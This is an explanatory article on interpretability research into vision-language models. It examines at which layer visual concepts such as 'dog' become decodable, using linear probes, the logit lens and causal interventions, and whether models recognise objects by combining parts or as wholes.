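# Where a visual concept first appears inside a vision-language model, and whether it is built from parts or detected whole

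## The two questions, and the model in which they are asked

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Some of these models score how well a picture matches a caption, and others answer questions about the picture in ordinary sentences. To recognise a dog in a photograph, either kind turns the pixels into lists of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer until a simple calculation on them yields "dog".

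Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, ask two questions about this process. One is where along the layers the category first appears. The other is how the network gets there: whether it combines features for parts, such as ears, noses and legs, or responds to something that marks out the dog as a whole. (A feature, in this literature, is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that goes with some property of the image.)

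The answers to these two questions constrain each other, because a network that builds "dog" out of ears and noses must represent ears and noses before it represents "dog". Results that seem to conflict often depend on different meanings of "layer", "appears" or "part".

### From photograph to answer

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) separates two families of vision-language model. Models such as CLIP have one encoder for images and another for text, and people use them to search for or classify images. Models that answer in text use a small network, called the connector, to join a vision encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model.

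LLaVA-1.5 is one of the models that answer in text. It is convenient to study because its design is simple and several research groups have analyzed its internals. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), its vision encoder has 24 layers and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, its connector has two layers, and its language model, Vicuna-7B, has 32 layers.

Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the encoder first cuts it into 576 patches, 24 across and 24 down, each 14 by 14 pixels. One patch may show the tip of an ear, another an eye and some fur, and many show only grass. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, called the vision transformer. A learned matrix converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. In LLaVA-1.5, each patch vector has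 1,024 numbers (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). At this stage, the vector for the tip of the ear depends only on the 588 colour values inside its own patch and the patch's position in the grid.

The encoder's layers then revise these vectors. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the network compares every patch with every other, turns the comparisons into weights, and gives each patch a weighted sum of information from the whole grid. The feed-forward step works on each patch separately. Both steps add their result to the vector and leave the old content in the sum. If h is the vector of one patch, the layer computes

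h′ = h + attention(h, all patches)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

leaving aside some rescaling. The running sum is the residual stream. It has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply one measuring tool at any depth, and what an early layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that starts from learned values and doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It collects information from all the patches through attention, and a classifier built on the encoder uses its final state as a summary of the image. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses only the 576 patch vectors, which *OnceSelect* (2026) specifies are taken from the second-to-last encoder layer. The connector then maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the size of the language model's word vectors. The first LLaVA did this with a single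 matrix multiplication, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes as a projection into the word-embedding space.

Inside the language model, the converted vectors become image tokens, which come before the question ("What animal is this?"). A token in the language model can't attend to tokens that come after it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that image tokens placed before the question therefore can't take in information from it, so at every layer they hold information from the image alone. The question tokens do take in information from the image tokens. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the end of the prompt into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and "dog" scores highest if the model answers correctly.

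### Two stacks of layers

"Layer 10" is ambiguous in such a model. In LLaVA-1.5 the image passes through 23 encoder layers and then 32 language-model layers. Encoder layer 10 is the tenth of these 55 layers, while language-model layer 10 is the thirty-third. A finding that the dog "emerges at layer 10" could therefore mean that it emerges during the early processing of texture and outline, or well after the encoder has finished.

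Encoders also differ in depth. The three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built have 12, 24 and 32 layers, so layer 10 is near the end of the smallest but less than a third of the way through the largest. Some researchers therefore report depth as a fraction of the total. This puts models on a common scale, but it doesn't show that the halfway point is the same stage of processing in each.

Newer designs make it harder to separate the encoder's work from the language model's. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one image token. According to its developers' *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. If a dog signal grows stronger at layer 2 of the language model, the increase might therefore come entirely from the added encoder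 features.

Whether the side entrances matter varies from model to model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the altered version to only the main entrance or only the side entrances, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, altering the input to the main entrance changed 65 to 74% of answers, and altering the input to the side entrances changed none. DeepStack, the model from which Qwen3-VL borrowed the idea, showed the reverse: 63% of answers followed the side entrances and 5% the main one. The experiment tested only colour, and categories could behave differently, but two models with the same design can rely on image input at different depths. Other models, including Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, which *What Does the Visual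 Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines, have no separate vision encoder, so they have only one stack of layers to count.

### What it means for a concept to appear

Researchers use at least three criteria for "first appears". The onset layer is the first layer at which a concept meets the chosen criterion, so it is defined only when both the stack and the criterion are specified.

One criterion is that a probe can decode the concept. The researcher runs many labelled images through the model, records the vectors at one layer, trains a simple classifier (the probe) to predict "dog" from them, and tests it on new images. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each category. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that if the probe fails, the information is not linearly available at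 that layer, but that a successful probe shows only that the information is there and doesn't show that the model uses it.

Another criterion is that the concept can be decoded with the model's own output step. The test for this, called the logit lens, requires no additional training. The researcher applies the final output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between, and checks which word or class scores highest.

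The remaining criterion is causal, meaning that changing the concept inside the model changes the answer. The researcher may delete vectors, add a direction that stands for "cat", or copy values from a run on a cat photograph into the run on the dog photograph. A specific change in the answer, from "dog" to "cat", is informative. An answer that is merely wrong proves little, because damaging the first layer also causes that, long before the model has formed the concept of a dog.

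A category should become decodable by a linear probe no later than it becomes readable through the output matrix, and possibly much earlier. The output matrix is itself a linear classifier with fixed directions, so a probe with enough training data could read whatever the matrix can, and it may also find the category along directions that the matrix ignores. In a 12-layer vision transformer, the internal directions seem to line up with the output space only from about layer 9, according to Sonia Joseph's essay *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*. A logit lens applied before that layer may show nothing only because the information is in another format.

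The causal criterion has no such ordering. A model can carry information that it never uses, and it can stop using a set of vectors while the information in them is still fully decodable.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the divergence within the language model of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5. Linear probes on the averaged image tokens predicted which of the thousand ImageNet categories an image belonged to. They did this at layers throughout the model, about as well as classifiers built directly on self-supervised image encoders. By the probe criterion, the category is therefore present almost from the start and most likely came from the encoder. The researchers also changed what the model described by averaging the vectors for images of one class, subtracting the average for another, and adding the difference to the image tokens. When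 they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, still outdoors. Directions from the output matrix, which a logit lens relies on, steered the model no better than random vectors.

The same push also had less effect in later layers. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed coherent. They infer that the necessary image information has by then reached the text tokens. Coherence is a coarser measure than naming the right animal, so the exact layer is uncertain. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 and found readouts close to random guessing from the shallow layers to the middle ones. Exact categories emerged only between the middle and deep layers. If the two models are alike in this respect, the word "dog" oddly becomes readable at the image tokens at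 about the time the model stops depending on them. *LatentLens* (2026) makes this somewhat less puzzling, because it compares image tokens with the model's internal representations of text and obtains sensible descriptions at all layers.

Causal tests can also place a concept in late layers, depending on where in the prompt the researcher intervenes. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have a third leg, and asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL how many legs there were. The model usually gave the familiar number. In about half of these failures, a probe found the true count at some intermediate layer. But copying the state at the end of the prompt from one run into the other had little effect on the answer before layers 21 to 23, and the effect more than tripled at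 layer 27. This is compatible with an early hand-over from image to text, because the test measured leg counts rather than categories and intervened at the end of the prompt rather than on an image token. Describing a causal onset therefore requires a position as well as a layer.

One model's figure also does not apply to other models. Veikherman and colleagues studied colours, materials and shapes in two models and found no universal layer at which visual evidence becomes accessible. They also estimate that the needed evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's.

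### Four accounts of the dog

In part-based accounts, the network computes its "dog" feature from features for parts. In the simplest version, ear, nose, paw and tail each add to a total, and the "dog" feature depends only on that total, regardless of where the parts are. A stricter version also requires the parts to be arranged correctly, with the ears above the eyes and the legs below the body.

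In holistic accounts, the network detects a concept without first detecting its parts as separate features. It may respond to a small local pattern that is typical enough by itself, such as a patch of dog fur, or to the overall form. "Holistic" is an awkward name for the first version, but it is grouped with the second here because neither uses parts as an intermediate step.

Four test images show the differences: an ear on a blank background, a dog cut into its parts and rearranged, a black silhouette, and a square of fur.

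| Account | Isolated ear | Scrambled dog | Silhouette | Patch of fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally of parts | A weak "dog" signal, one contribution among several | Nearly the full signal, since all the parts remain | A signal only as far as the outline reveals parts | Little or nothing; fur is not a part |
| Parts with their spatial relations | "Ear", but hardly any "dog" | A marked drop, while the part features stay active | A signal if ears, legs and tail show in the right places | Nothing |
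| Local signature | "Dog" only if the ear carries the signature | The full signal, if the pieces are larger than the signature | Nothing | The full signal |
| Overall form | Nothing | A marked drop | A strong signal | Nothing |

The scrambled dog separates the tally and the local signature from the two accounts that need arrangement, and the patch of fur then distinguishes the tally from the local signature. None of the four images cleanly tells spatially related parts apart from overall form, because a silhouette shows the outlines of parts in their proper places. Those two accounts differ in what happens inside the network. If it relies on parts, features for ears and legs become active before "dog" does, and suppressing them weakens "dog", whereas a network that relies on overall form has no such features to suppress.

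*Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) observes that ears alone may be enough to identify a rabbit, though they often do not discriminate well. A network that outputs "rabbit" when shown only a pair of ears might be giving heavy weight to one part, or it might be detecting a rabbit-specific pattern that happens to be ear-shaped. To tell these apart, one would have to look for an intermediate "ear" feature that also responds to the ears of dogs and cats.

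The effect of scrambling an image depends much on where it is cut. Cutting an animal at its joints leaves each part whole, but a fine grid of squares destroys the parts as well as their arrangement, so even a model that only tallies parts should do worse. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, 2025) avoids some of this problem by using pairs of images that keep the same local texture but rearrange the parts into a different object. A model that relies on local texture alone cannot get both right. The 86 models compared differed widely, so the answer may depend on the particular network rather than hold for vision models in general.

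A single network may also use both, recognising a Dalmatian by its coat pattern and a dachshund by its outline. Models do at least seem to have the means to respond to shape. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes could still tell object from background in several models after the experimenters had randomised the textures. Separating an object from its background is easier than naming it, though, and the study does not rule out that the models also use texture when it is available.

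### A patch is not a window

In a vision transformer, we can't choose between these accounts just by looking at individual patches of an intact photograph. Even if the vector for a patch of fur already contains "dog", that does not establish the local-signature account.

In older image classifiers, it was safer to assume that the activity at one position described that part of the image. Each unit in a convolutional network draws on a small area of the image, and that area widens through the layers. InceptionV1, whose dog and car circuits became standard examples, is a convolutional network and has no attention heads or residual stream, as Neel Nanda notes in *200 COP in MI*. In the vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, only the feed-forward step is local, and "the self-attention layers are global". From the first attention step on, the vector at a patch of fur can include information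 from the dog's muzzle, its lead or the lawn.

In the first layer, attention can pass on only what the patches hold at that point, which is little more than colours and edges, so there is no "dog" signal to copy. Some layers later there may be one. If the network has recognised the dog at the muzzle, attention can copy that result to the patches showing the fur, the tail and the grass. A map of the patches that carry the "dog" signal will then show where the signal is now, but not where it arose.

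In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) blocked attention between patches, and the share of final-layer patches for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. The network was never trained with this attention blocked, so the drop probably overstates how much the patches depend on each other.

Interventions on text-answering models give mixed evidence about whether information about an object stays in the image tokens over it. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting the tokens over an object, along with their neighbours, hurt LLaVA-1.5's ability to identify it more than deleting a similar number at random, so much of the information stays near the object. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the encoder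 tokens with a strong effect on the answer often lie outside the region the question is about. A "dog" signal at a patch of fur therefore supports the local signature only if it remains when the rest of the dog is removed from the input.

Even when a signal's origin is known, it still needs a name, and image patches have no equivalent of the fixed list of tens of thousands of words that a language model processes. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", all of which are accurate descriptions. Automatic labelling has the same problem. A feature for dogs in general can be labelled "Border Collie", or a feature for Border Collies can be labelled "dog".

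The onset layer depends on the choice of label, even for the same picture and criterion. Joseph applied a logit lens to a picture of a cat, using ImageNet's thousand classes as a makeshift vocabulary. Just before the ninth block, the readout was "dog", which is the wrong animal but still an animal. It became "cat" only just before the tenth, so "animal" had an earlier onset than "cat".

A borrowed vocabulary can also bias the results towards wholes. ImageNet's classes mostly name whole objects, including many breeds of dog but no dog's ear or bird's wing. A patch vector that represents "wing" must still be matched to one of these classes, and the nearest may well be "goldfinch". A network that works from parts would then appear to have recognised the whole bird at once.

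## Training a classifier on each layer to find where a category becomes decodable

The researcher supplies the labels for a linear probe, so the result doesn't depend on whether an existing vocabulary contains the right word. Given enough labelled photographs, a probe can test for "dog", "ear" or "Border Collie". According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to see how well classes separate at successive layers of convolutional networks. Researchers have since used them to rank vision encoders and to decode the board state from a network that plays Othello.

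### The procedure

Suppose someone wants to know where "dog" becomes decodable in a 12-layer encoder. They collect a few thousand photographs, half with a dog and half without, and set some aside for testing. The encoder's weights stay fixed. For each layer, they reduce the output to one vector per photograph and train a separate classifier on those vectors.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. If h is the vector for one photograph, the probe computes

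p(dog) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w · h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1, and anything above one half counts as "dog". Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the N training photographs, where y is 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise. The sum grows when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less prone to fit accidents of the training set. With more than two categories, each category k gets its own weights, and

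p(k) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Only accuracy on the held-out photographs shows whether the category is decodable. In a space of d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points are arranged in some special way. Base-size vision transformers use vectors of 768 numbers, so a probe trained on 700 photographs could score 100% on them even if the labels were random. Researchers plot held-out accuracy against layer and read the onset from the curve.

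The method used to reduce each photograph to one vector can substantially change the curve of classifier accuracy across layers. One option is to use the class token. But *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, does not encode information into its class token in early layers. With a class-token probe on that model, every category would seem decodable only in later layers, even if the patches encoded it earlier.

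Averaging all the patch vectors avoids this, at the risk of diluting small objects. A dog that covers 20 of 576 patches contributes about 3.5% of the average. The risk may be smaller than that figure suggests. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compared the patch average with the class token in DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, by using each to predict where objects were in a scene. For small animals, the patch average accounted for 91% of the variance in position and the class token for 87%. For large objects, the patch average did worse, at 77% against 89%. These results are for position, and averaging could affect category differently.

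A third option is to probe each patch separately. This shows which patches carry the signal, although attention may have copied it there from elsewhere in the image.

Each layer computes several intermediate vectors before its output, so "the vector at layer 5" is ambiguous. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed eight places within each layer of 15 vision encoders on 18 image datasets. Probing worked best on the hidden activation inside the feed-forward step in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and on the residual stream at the layer's output in 5.9%. The hidden activation is generally a longer vector than the residual stream, which gives the probe more weights, so some of its advantage may come from length alone.

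### One curve, four onset layers

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe for "dog or not" gives the following held-out accuracies over the 12 layers of an encoder:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 58 | 61 | 66 | 72 | 80 | 88 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |

Chance is 50%, since half the photographs show dogs. A classifier that receives only simple statistics of colour and texture, with no neural network involved, scores 60%. Four reasonable criteria then give four different onset layers:

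| Criterion | Accuracy needed | Onset layer |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | More than 50% | 1 |
| Five points above the colour-and-texture baseline | 65% | 3 |
| Halfway from the baseline to the maximum | 78.5% | 5 |
| Within two points of the maximum | 95% | 8 |

"Above chance" is the weakest of these criteria. At layer 1 the probe does worse than the colour statistics, so there is no reason to think the encoder has formed anything like a dog category by then. The last criterion is unstable because it depends on the flat end of the curve, where a one-point change can move the onset by a layer or more.

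Some researchers instead use a statistical criterion, requiring the probe to beat the baseline by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The onset then depends on the number of test photographs, even when the encoder is the same. With 200 photographs for each measurement, two standard errors is nearly 10 points in this example, and the onset is layer 4. With 1,000, it is a little over 4 points, and the onset is layer 3. With 40,000, even the one-point lead at layer 2 is large enough to meet the criterion.

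The criterion also matters when testing whether "ear" becomes decodable before "dog". If the "ear" probe never gets above 80%, perhaps because ears are small and often hidden, the model would appear to have no ear feature under a fixed threshold of 85%. The halfway criterion makes the comparison fairer by measuring each concept against its own baseline and maximum.

### Controls

A high score can have duller causes than a dog feature, and each of the usual controls removes one of them.

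The easiest control is to shuffle the labels over the whole collection and repeat the procedure. Held-out accuracy should drop to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure is flawed. Some test photographs may also be in the training set, or the researcher may have picked the best of many probes by its test score.

Shuffling doesn't show how much of the work the probe did by itself. For that, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks, which only the probe itself can learn. They studied language, where a control task gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. An equivalent for images might take 20 breeds of dog and 20 other kinds of object and flip a coin for each kind to put it in group A or group B. Nothing in the encoder's training could have led it to represent "group A", so a probe that sorts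 new photographs into the right group must have memorised which kinds belong together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the probe scores 97% on "dog or not" and 70% on the arbitrary groups, its selectivity is 27 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

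*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks because they are best solved by pure memorisation, which makes them rather trivial and unlike real language. Control tasks have a further problem with images, because a late layer that cleanly separates all 40 kinds of object also makes it easy for a probe to sort them into arbitrary groups. Control accuracy then rises and selectivity falls, even though the layer holds more information about categories than earlier layers. Selectivity is therefore more useful for checking the probe than for measuring the layer.

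Another control is to probe an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights, which shows how much a probe can decode before the encoder has learned anything. Random layers often preserve differences in colour and layout. In the DINOv3 experiment on object position, probes on the untrained network explained 41% of the variance in position for people and 17% for animals, while probes on the trained network averaged 88% over all objects.

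The untrained network can also serve as a baseline at every layer. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) used it this way for encoders given pictures of printed words. It measured how often related nouns ended up close together and applied the two-standard-error criterion. Several encoders, including base-size CLIP and the two largest DINOv3 models, diverged from the baseline from the middle layers on. One smaller DINOv3 model did so mainly at its last layer, and others stayed close to the baseline throughout.

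The choice of photographs needs as much care as the choice of network. If most of the dogs stand on grass and most of the other objects don't, a probe for grass will pass as a probe for dogs. Matched backgrounds solve this: every kind of scene should appear equally often with a dog and without one. The "not dog" photographs also determine how hard the task is. To tell a dog from a car, it is enough to detect fur. A wolf has fur too, along with pointed ears, a muzzle and four legs, so a probe that separates dogs from wolves needs something more specific, and its curve will probably rise later. (Wolves tend to appear in snow and dogs in living rooms, so near categories need matched backgrounds as well.)

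None of these controls can show whether the model uses what the probe finds. That requires an intervention. Suppose the later layers read the residual stream only through a matrix M, and v is a direction for which Mv = 0. Nothing written along v affects those layers, but a probe can still read it perfectly by setting w = v. For example, a texture statistic from layer 2 might persist in the residual stream and separate dogs from cars at every later layer without affecting any of the model's answers.

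### Category curves in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders

Measured curves mostly rise towards the end, like the invented one. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained a probe on each layer of SigLIP 2, an encoder that, like CLIP, learned from images paired with captions. The probes sorted photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes, and their accuracy rose steadily from 12.8% at layer 0 to 86.3% at layer 26. Chance is 0.1%, so by the weakest criterion the categories are already "present" at layer 0, which mainly shows how much colour and texture reveal about a photograph's content. The same study also tried to reconstruct the pixels from each layer. Reconstruction quality fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, meaning that the squared error grew about sevenfold while the categories became easier to read.

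DINOv3, which learned without captions, behaves similarly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that classification accuracy increases smoothly over the layers of the 7-billion-parameter version. Captions therefore don't seem necessary for categories to build up gradually.

Spatial information often follows a different pattern across layers. In DINOv3, depth estimation and point matching between views were best around layer 32 and then declined somewhat. *Sophon* (2026) probed DINOv2 and SigLIP for the direction of one object from another and got the best results, above roughly 85%, in layers 11 to 20. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compared encoders on several spatial tasks and found that the best layers were 17 to 19 of 24 in a large CLIP model and 16 to 22 of 27 in SigLIP, but 23 or 24 of 24 in DINOv2.

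An encoder that recognises a dog by the arrangement of its parts needs information about position before it has finished forming the category. In most of these models, position becomes decodable before category, which is consistent with recognition by parts. But the same order would appear if the encoder handled position and category independently, so it doesn't show that the encoder uses the position of an ear to compute "dog".

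These studies mostly report the best layer rather than the onset, and the best layer also depends on the test. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, Odonnat and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 85.4% at the output of a vision transformer trained with labels, and 90.2% at the best place inside it. In the DINOv3 model of the same size, the output was already the best place, at 94.8%. They also trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images. The best layer came earlier as the corruption got worse. This is probably because the late layers depend on details that the corruption destroys, so it doesn't show that an encoder recognises blurred objects sooner.

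There is less evidence on whether "animal" becomes decodable before "dog", and "dog" before "Border Collie". *Task Matrices* (2025) comes close to testing this in CLIP. It fitted a linear map from each layer of the original model to the output of a version fine-tuned on one dataset, then measured how well the mapped vectors classified images. Performance improved gradually with depth on most datasets. On Stanford Cars (196 models of car) and SUN397 (397 types of scene), it stayed low through the early and middle layers and climbed quickly only near the end.

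That fits the idea that fine distinctions appear in late layers, but the number of classes could explain part of it. With 397 classes, many more wrong answers are close to the right one, so a moderately imprecise representation reduces accuracy more than it would with ten. Scene types are also not as fine-grained as breeds. A cleaner test would use the same photographs and the same number of classes for both coarse and fine categories.

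*The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) compared broad and fine categories on the same photographs, though at only three points in the model. It trained a separate probe for each level of a biological taxonomy on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder output, connector output and last language-model layer. The probes did well at most levels. At the finest level of the plant dataset, which has 4,271 classes, they reached about 65%. The model's own answers fell further behind the probes as the categories became finer, so for plants at least, much of the fine-grained information that reaches the language model is missing from its answers.

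### A yellow banana in black and white

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) used objects' typical colours to separate what an encoder represents about an object from what is visible in the pixels. They collected up to five photographs of each of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. They converted the photographs to greyscale, evened out the brightness, and trained probes on the averaged patch representations to predict which of ten colours was typical of the object.

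They also kept all photographs of each kind of object together, in either the training set or the test set. A probe tested on bananas was trained without any, so it couldn't have memorised that bananas are yellow. It could succeed only if the encoder represented a grey banana similarly to other yellow things.

On greyscale photographs, probes on the best layers of five encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, identified the object's colour with 40.2 to 43.8% accuracy, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the ranking of the encoders means little. Scores were 33 to 40 points higher with colour photographs. A further check used pictures of objects in the wrong colour, converted to greyscale. The probes could decode the objects' typical colour but not the wrong one, so leftover traces of pixel colour can't explain the result.

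A second set of probes identified the object itself. Object accuracy rose with depth in all five encoders, and colour accuracy tended to rise with it. In some encoders, though, colour accuracy was already high before object accuracy peaked, and in some it dropped at the end. Some of the colour signal may come from a coarse category such as "fruit" or "flower", which would be available before the exact object. Texture and material, which remain visible in greyscale, could also contribute, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to have excluded them.

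Their most important result for the onset question comes from comparing encoders before and after they became part of a model that answers in text:

| Encoder and the model built on it | Object accuracy, original encoder | Object accuracy, encoder after joint training | Best object accuracy inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP in Molmo | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| CLIP in mPLUG-Owl | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
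| SigLIP in PaliGemma | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

After joint training, a linear probe on averaged patches from mPLUG-Owl's encoder lost most of its accuracy at identifying objects. Accuracy was much higher at the output of the connector, before the language model. The connector receives the photograph only through the encoder, so the encoder must have passed the information on in a form the first probe couldn't read. Chen and colleagues suggest that joint training reformatted the information rather than removing it. Averaging may also have hidden some of it, because mPLUG-Owl's connector can attend to individual patches, while an average loses some of the differences between them.

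An onset layer can therefore mark a change in how information is represented. Someone who probed only the finished mPLUG-Owl would conclude that objects emerge in the connector, although the encoder had most likely already done the visual processing. Curves measured on the original CLIP may also not hold for the copy of CLIP inside a finished model.

### Dog breeds at the end of the prompt

Probes inside the language model can be trained on different tokens. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), a study of document reading, trained separate probes on the average of the image tokens, the question tokens, and all tokens, and on the last token alone. Rajaram and colleagues trained probes on averaged image tokens and found ImageNet categories throughout the language model. Unlike the image tokens, the last token starts with no information about the image and can get it only through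 attention.

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to identify a dog's breed from the last token of the prompt. They gave LLaVA-1.5 ImageNet photographs of dogs, each with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. They kept only the photographs for which the model confidently answered yes, and trained one probe for each of the language model's 32 layers. Accuracy began to rise in layers 1 and 2, so some information about the breed reaches the last token almost immediately.

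The correct answer to this question is "yes" for both a poodle and a husky, but the vector at the last token still distinguishes them. A probe can therefore decode the breed there, even though the model doesn't need it to answer.

Yu and Lee then kept the probes fixed and changed the question. When they replaced "show" with "feature", accuracy hardly changed in layers 1 to 4, fell sharply in the middle layers (by about 40% at layer 13) and recovered in deeper layers. When they replaced "animal" with "plane", so that the right answer became no, accuracy stayed low through the final layer. When they asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then declined. They infer four stages from these patterns: taking in the image (layers 1 to 4), combining it with the wording (5 to 11), reaching a decision (12 to 15) and preparing the form of the answer (from 16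 on).

LLaVA-NeXT with a LLaMA-3 language model showed nearly the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL, sensitivity to wording began at layer 2, and the stage that Yu and Lee identify with reasoning ran from about layer 10 to layer 20. Yu and Lee attribute the difference to the design of the underlying language model, but with only three models tested, other explanations remain possible.

The evidence for the stages is less direct than their names suggest. A fixed probe fails when the breed is encoded along a different direction in the vector, even if it is still just as decodable. A 40% drop after a change of verb therefore doesn't mean that the model lost 40% of its information about the breed. Finding out whether any was lost would require training a new probe on the new wording. The experiment does show that in the middle layers the representation of the image at the end of the prompt depends heavily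 on how the question is phrased, so a breed probe trained with one question is unreliable with another.

### Relations between objects

If the arrangement of parts matters, the model has to represent relations between them. In *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) compared single items with relations in simple diagrams, where they could control both. Each diagram had five lettered nodes in various colours and shapes, joined by lines and arrows. They probed Qwen3-VL for properties of node A, properties of the connection between A and B, and totals such as the number of nodes.

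In a study of diagrams with coloured nodes, the first probes scored 100% on some patches because they had learned a simpler task. A probe for the colour of node A output the colour of whatever was in the patch, whether or not it was node A. Adding diagrams without a node A, for which the correct output was "absent", fixed this. A part probe for dogs could make the same error and output "ear" for any pointed shape, unless the training set contained pointed shapes that were not ears.

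With this correction, the colour and shape of node A became gradually more decodable over the encoder's layers, in patches at and near the node. The number of nodes was decodable almost everywhere, including on blank background. Properties of the connection stayed comparatively hard to decode from any image patch, in either the encoder or the language model. For most of these properties, accuracy jumped at the words in the question that named the two nodes. Yoshida and colleagues take this to mean that the language model assembles the relation once the text has identified the nodes involved.

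However, "late" is too strong for some of these relations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with flowcharts, which have text labels and conventional layouts, every property, including the relations, exceeded their threshold in the encoder. That threshold was only chance level among the possible answers, and they took the best patch in each layer, so luck could raise the score. Low decodability in the original diagrams also did not mean that the information was absent. Replacing the patches at the encoder's last layer that best predicted a connection's colour lowered the model's accuracy on that colour by 32.9 points more than replacing random patches did, so the answer evidently depended on those patches.

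Each probe in the image also read only one patch at a time, so it could miss a relation between two distant nodes if that information was spread over several patches. Arrow directions vary from one diagram to the next, whereas a dog's ears are above its muzzle in nearly every photograph. An encoder could therefore learn the arrangement of a dog's face during training and still fail on arrow directions. Qwen3-VL answered questions about arrow direction in flowcharts at chance level (50.0%), but it may still be able to tell a dog from a scrambled one.

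### When the text comes before the image

In LLaVA-1.5, the question comes after the image tokens and can't affect them, but in a model that accepts text before the image, the text can affect the image tokens through attention. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) tested what effect this earlier text has in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*.

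In one experiment, each picture showed three coloured shapes and followed a question, such as "Which shape is above the green square?" At each layer of the language model, a probe used the image tokens over one shape to predict whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy began near the chance level of 50% and peaked in the middle to late layers.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the question with empty text, a description of all the shapes in the picture, or a description of shapes that weren't there. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. Mentioning the shapes was not enough to raise accuracy, so the signal must come from what the question asks for.

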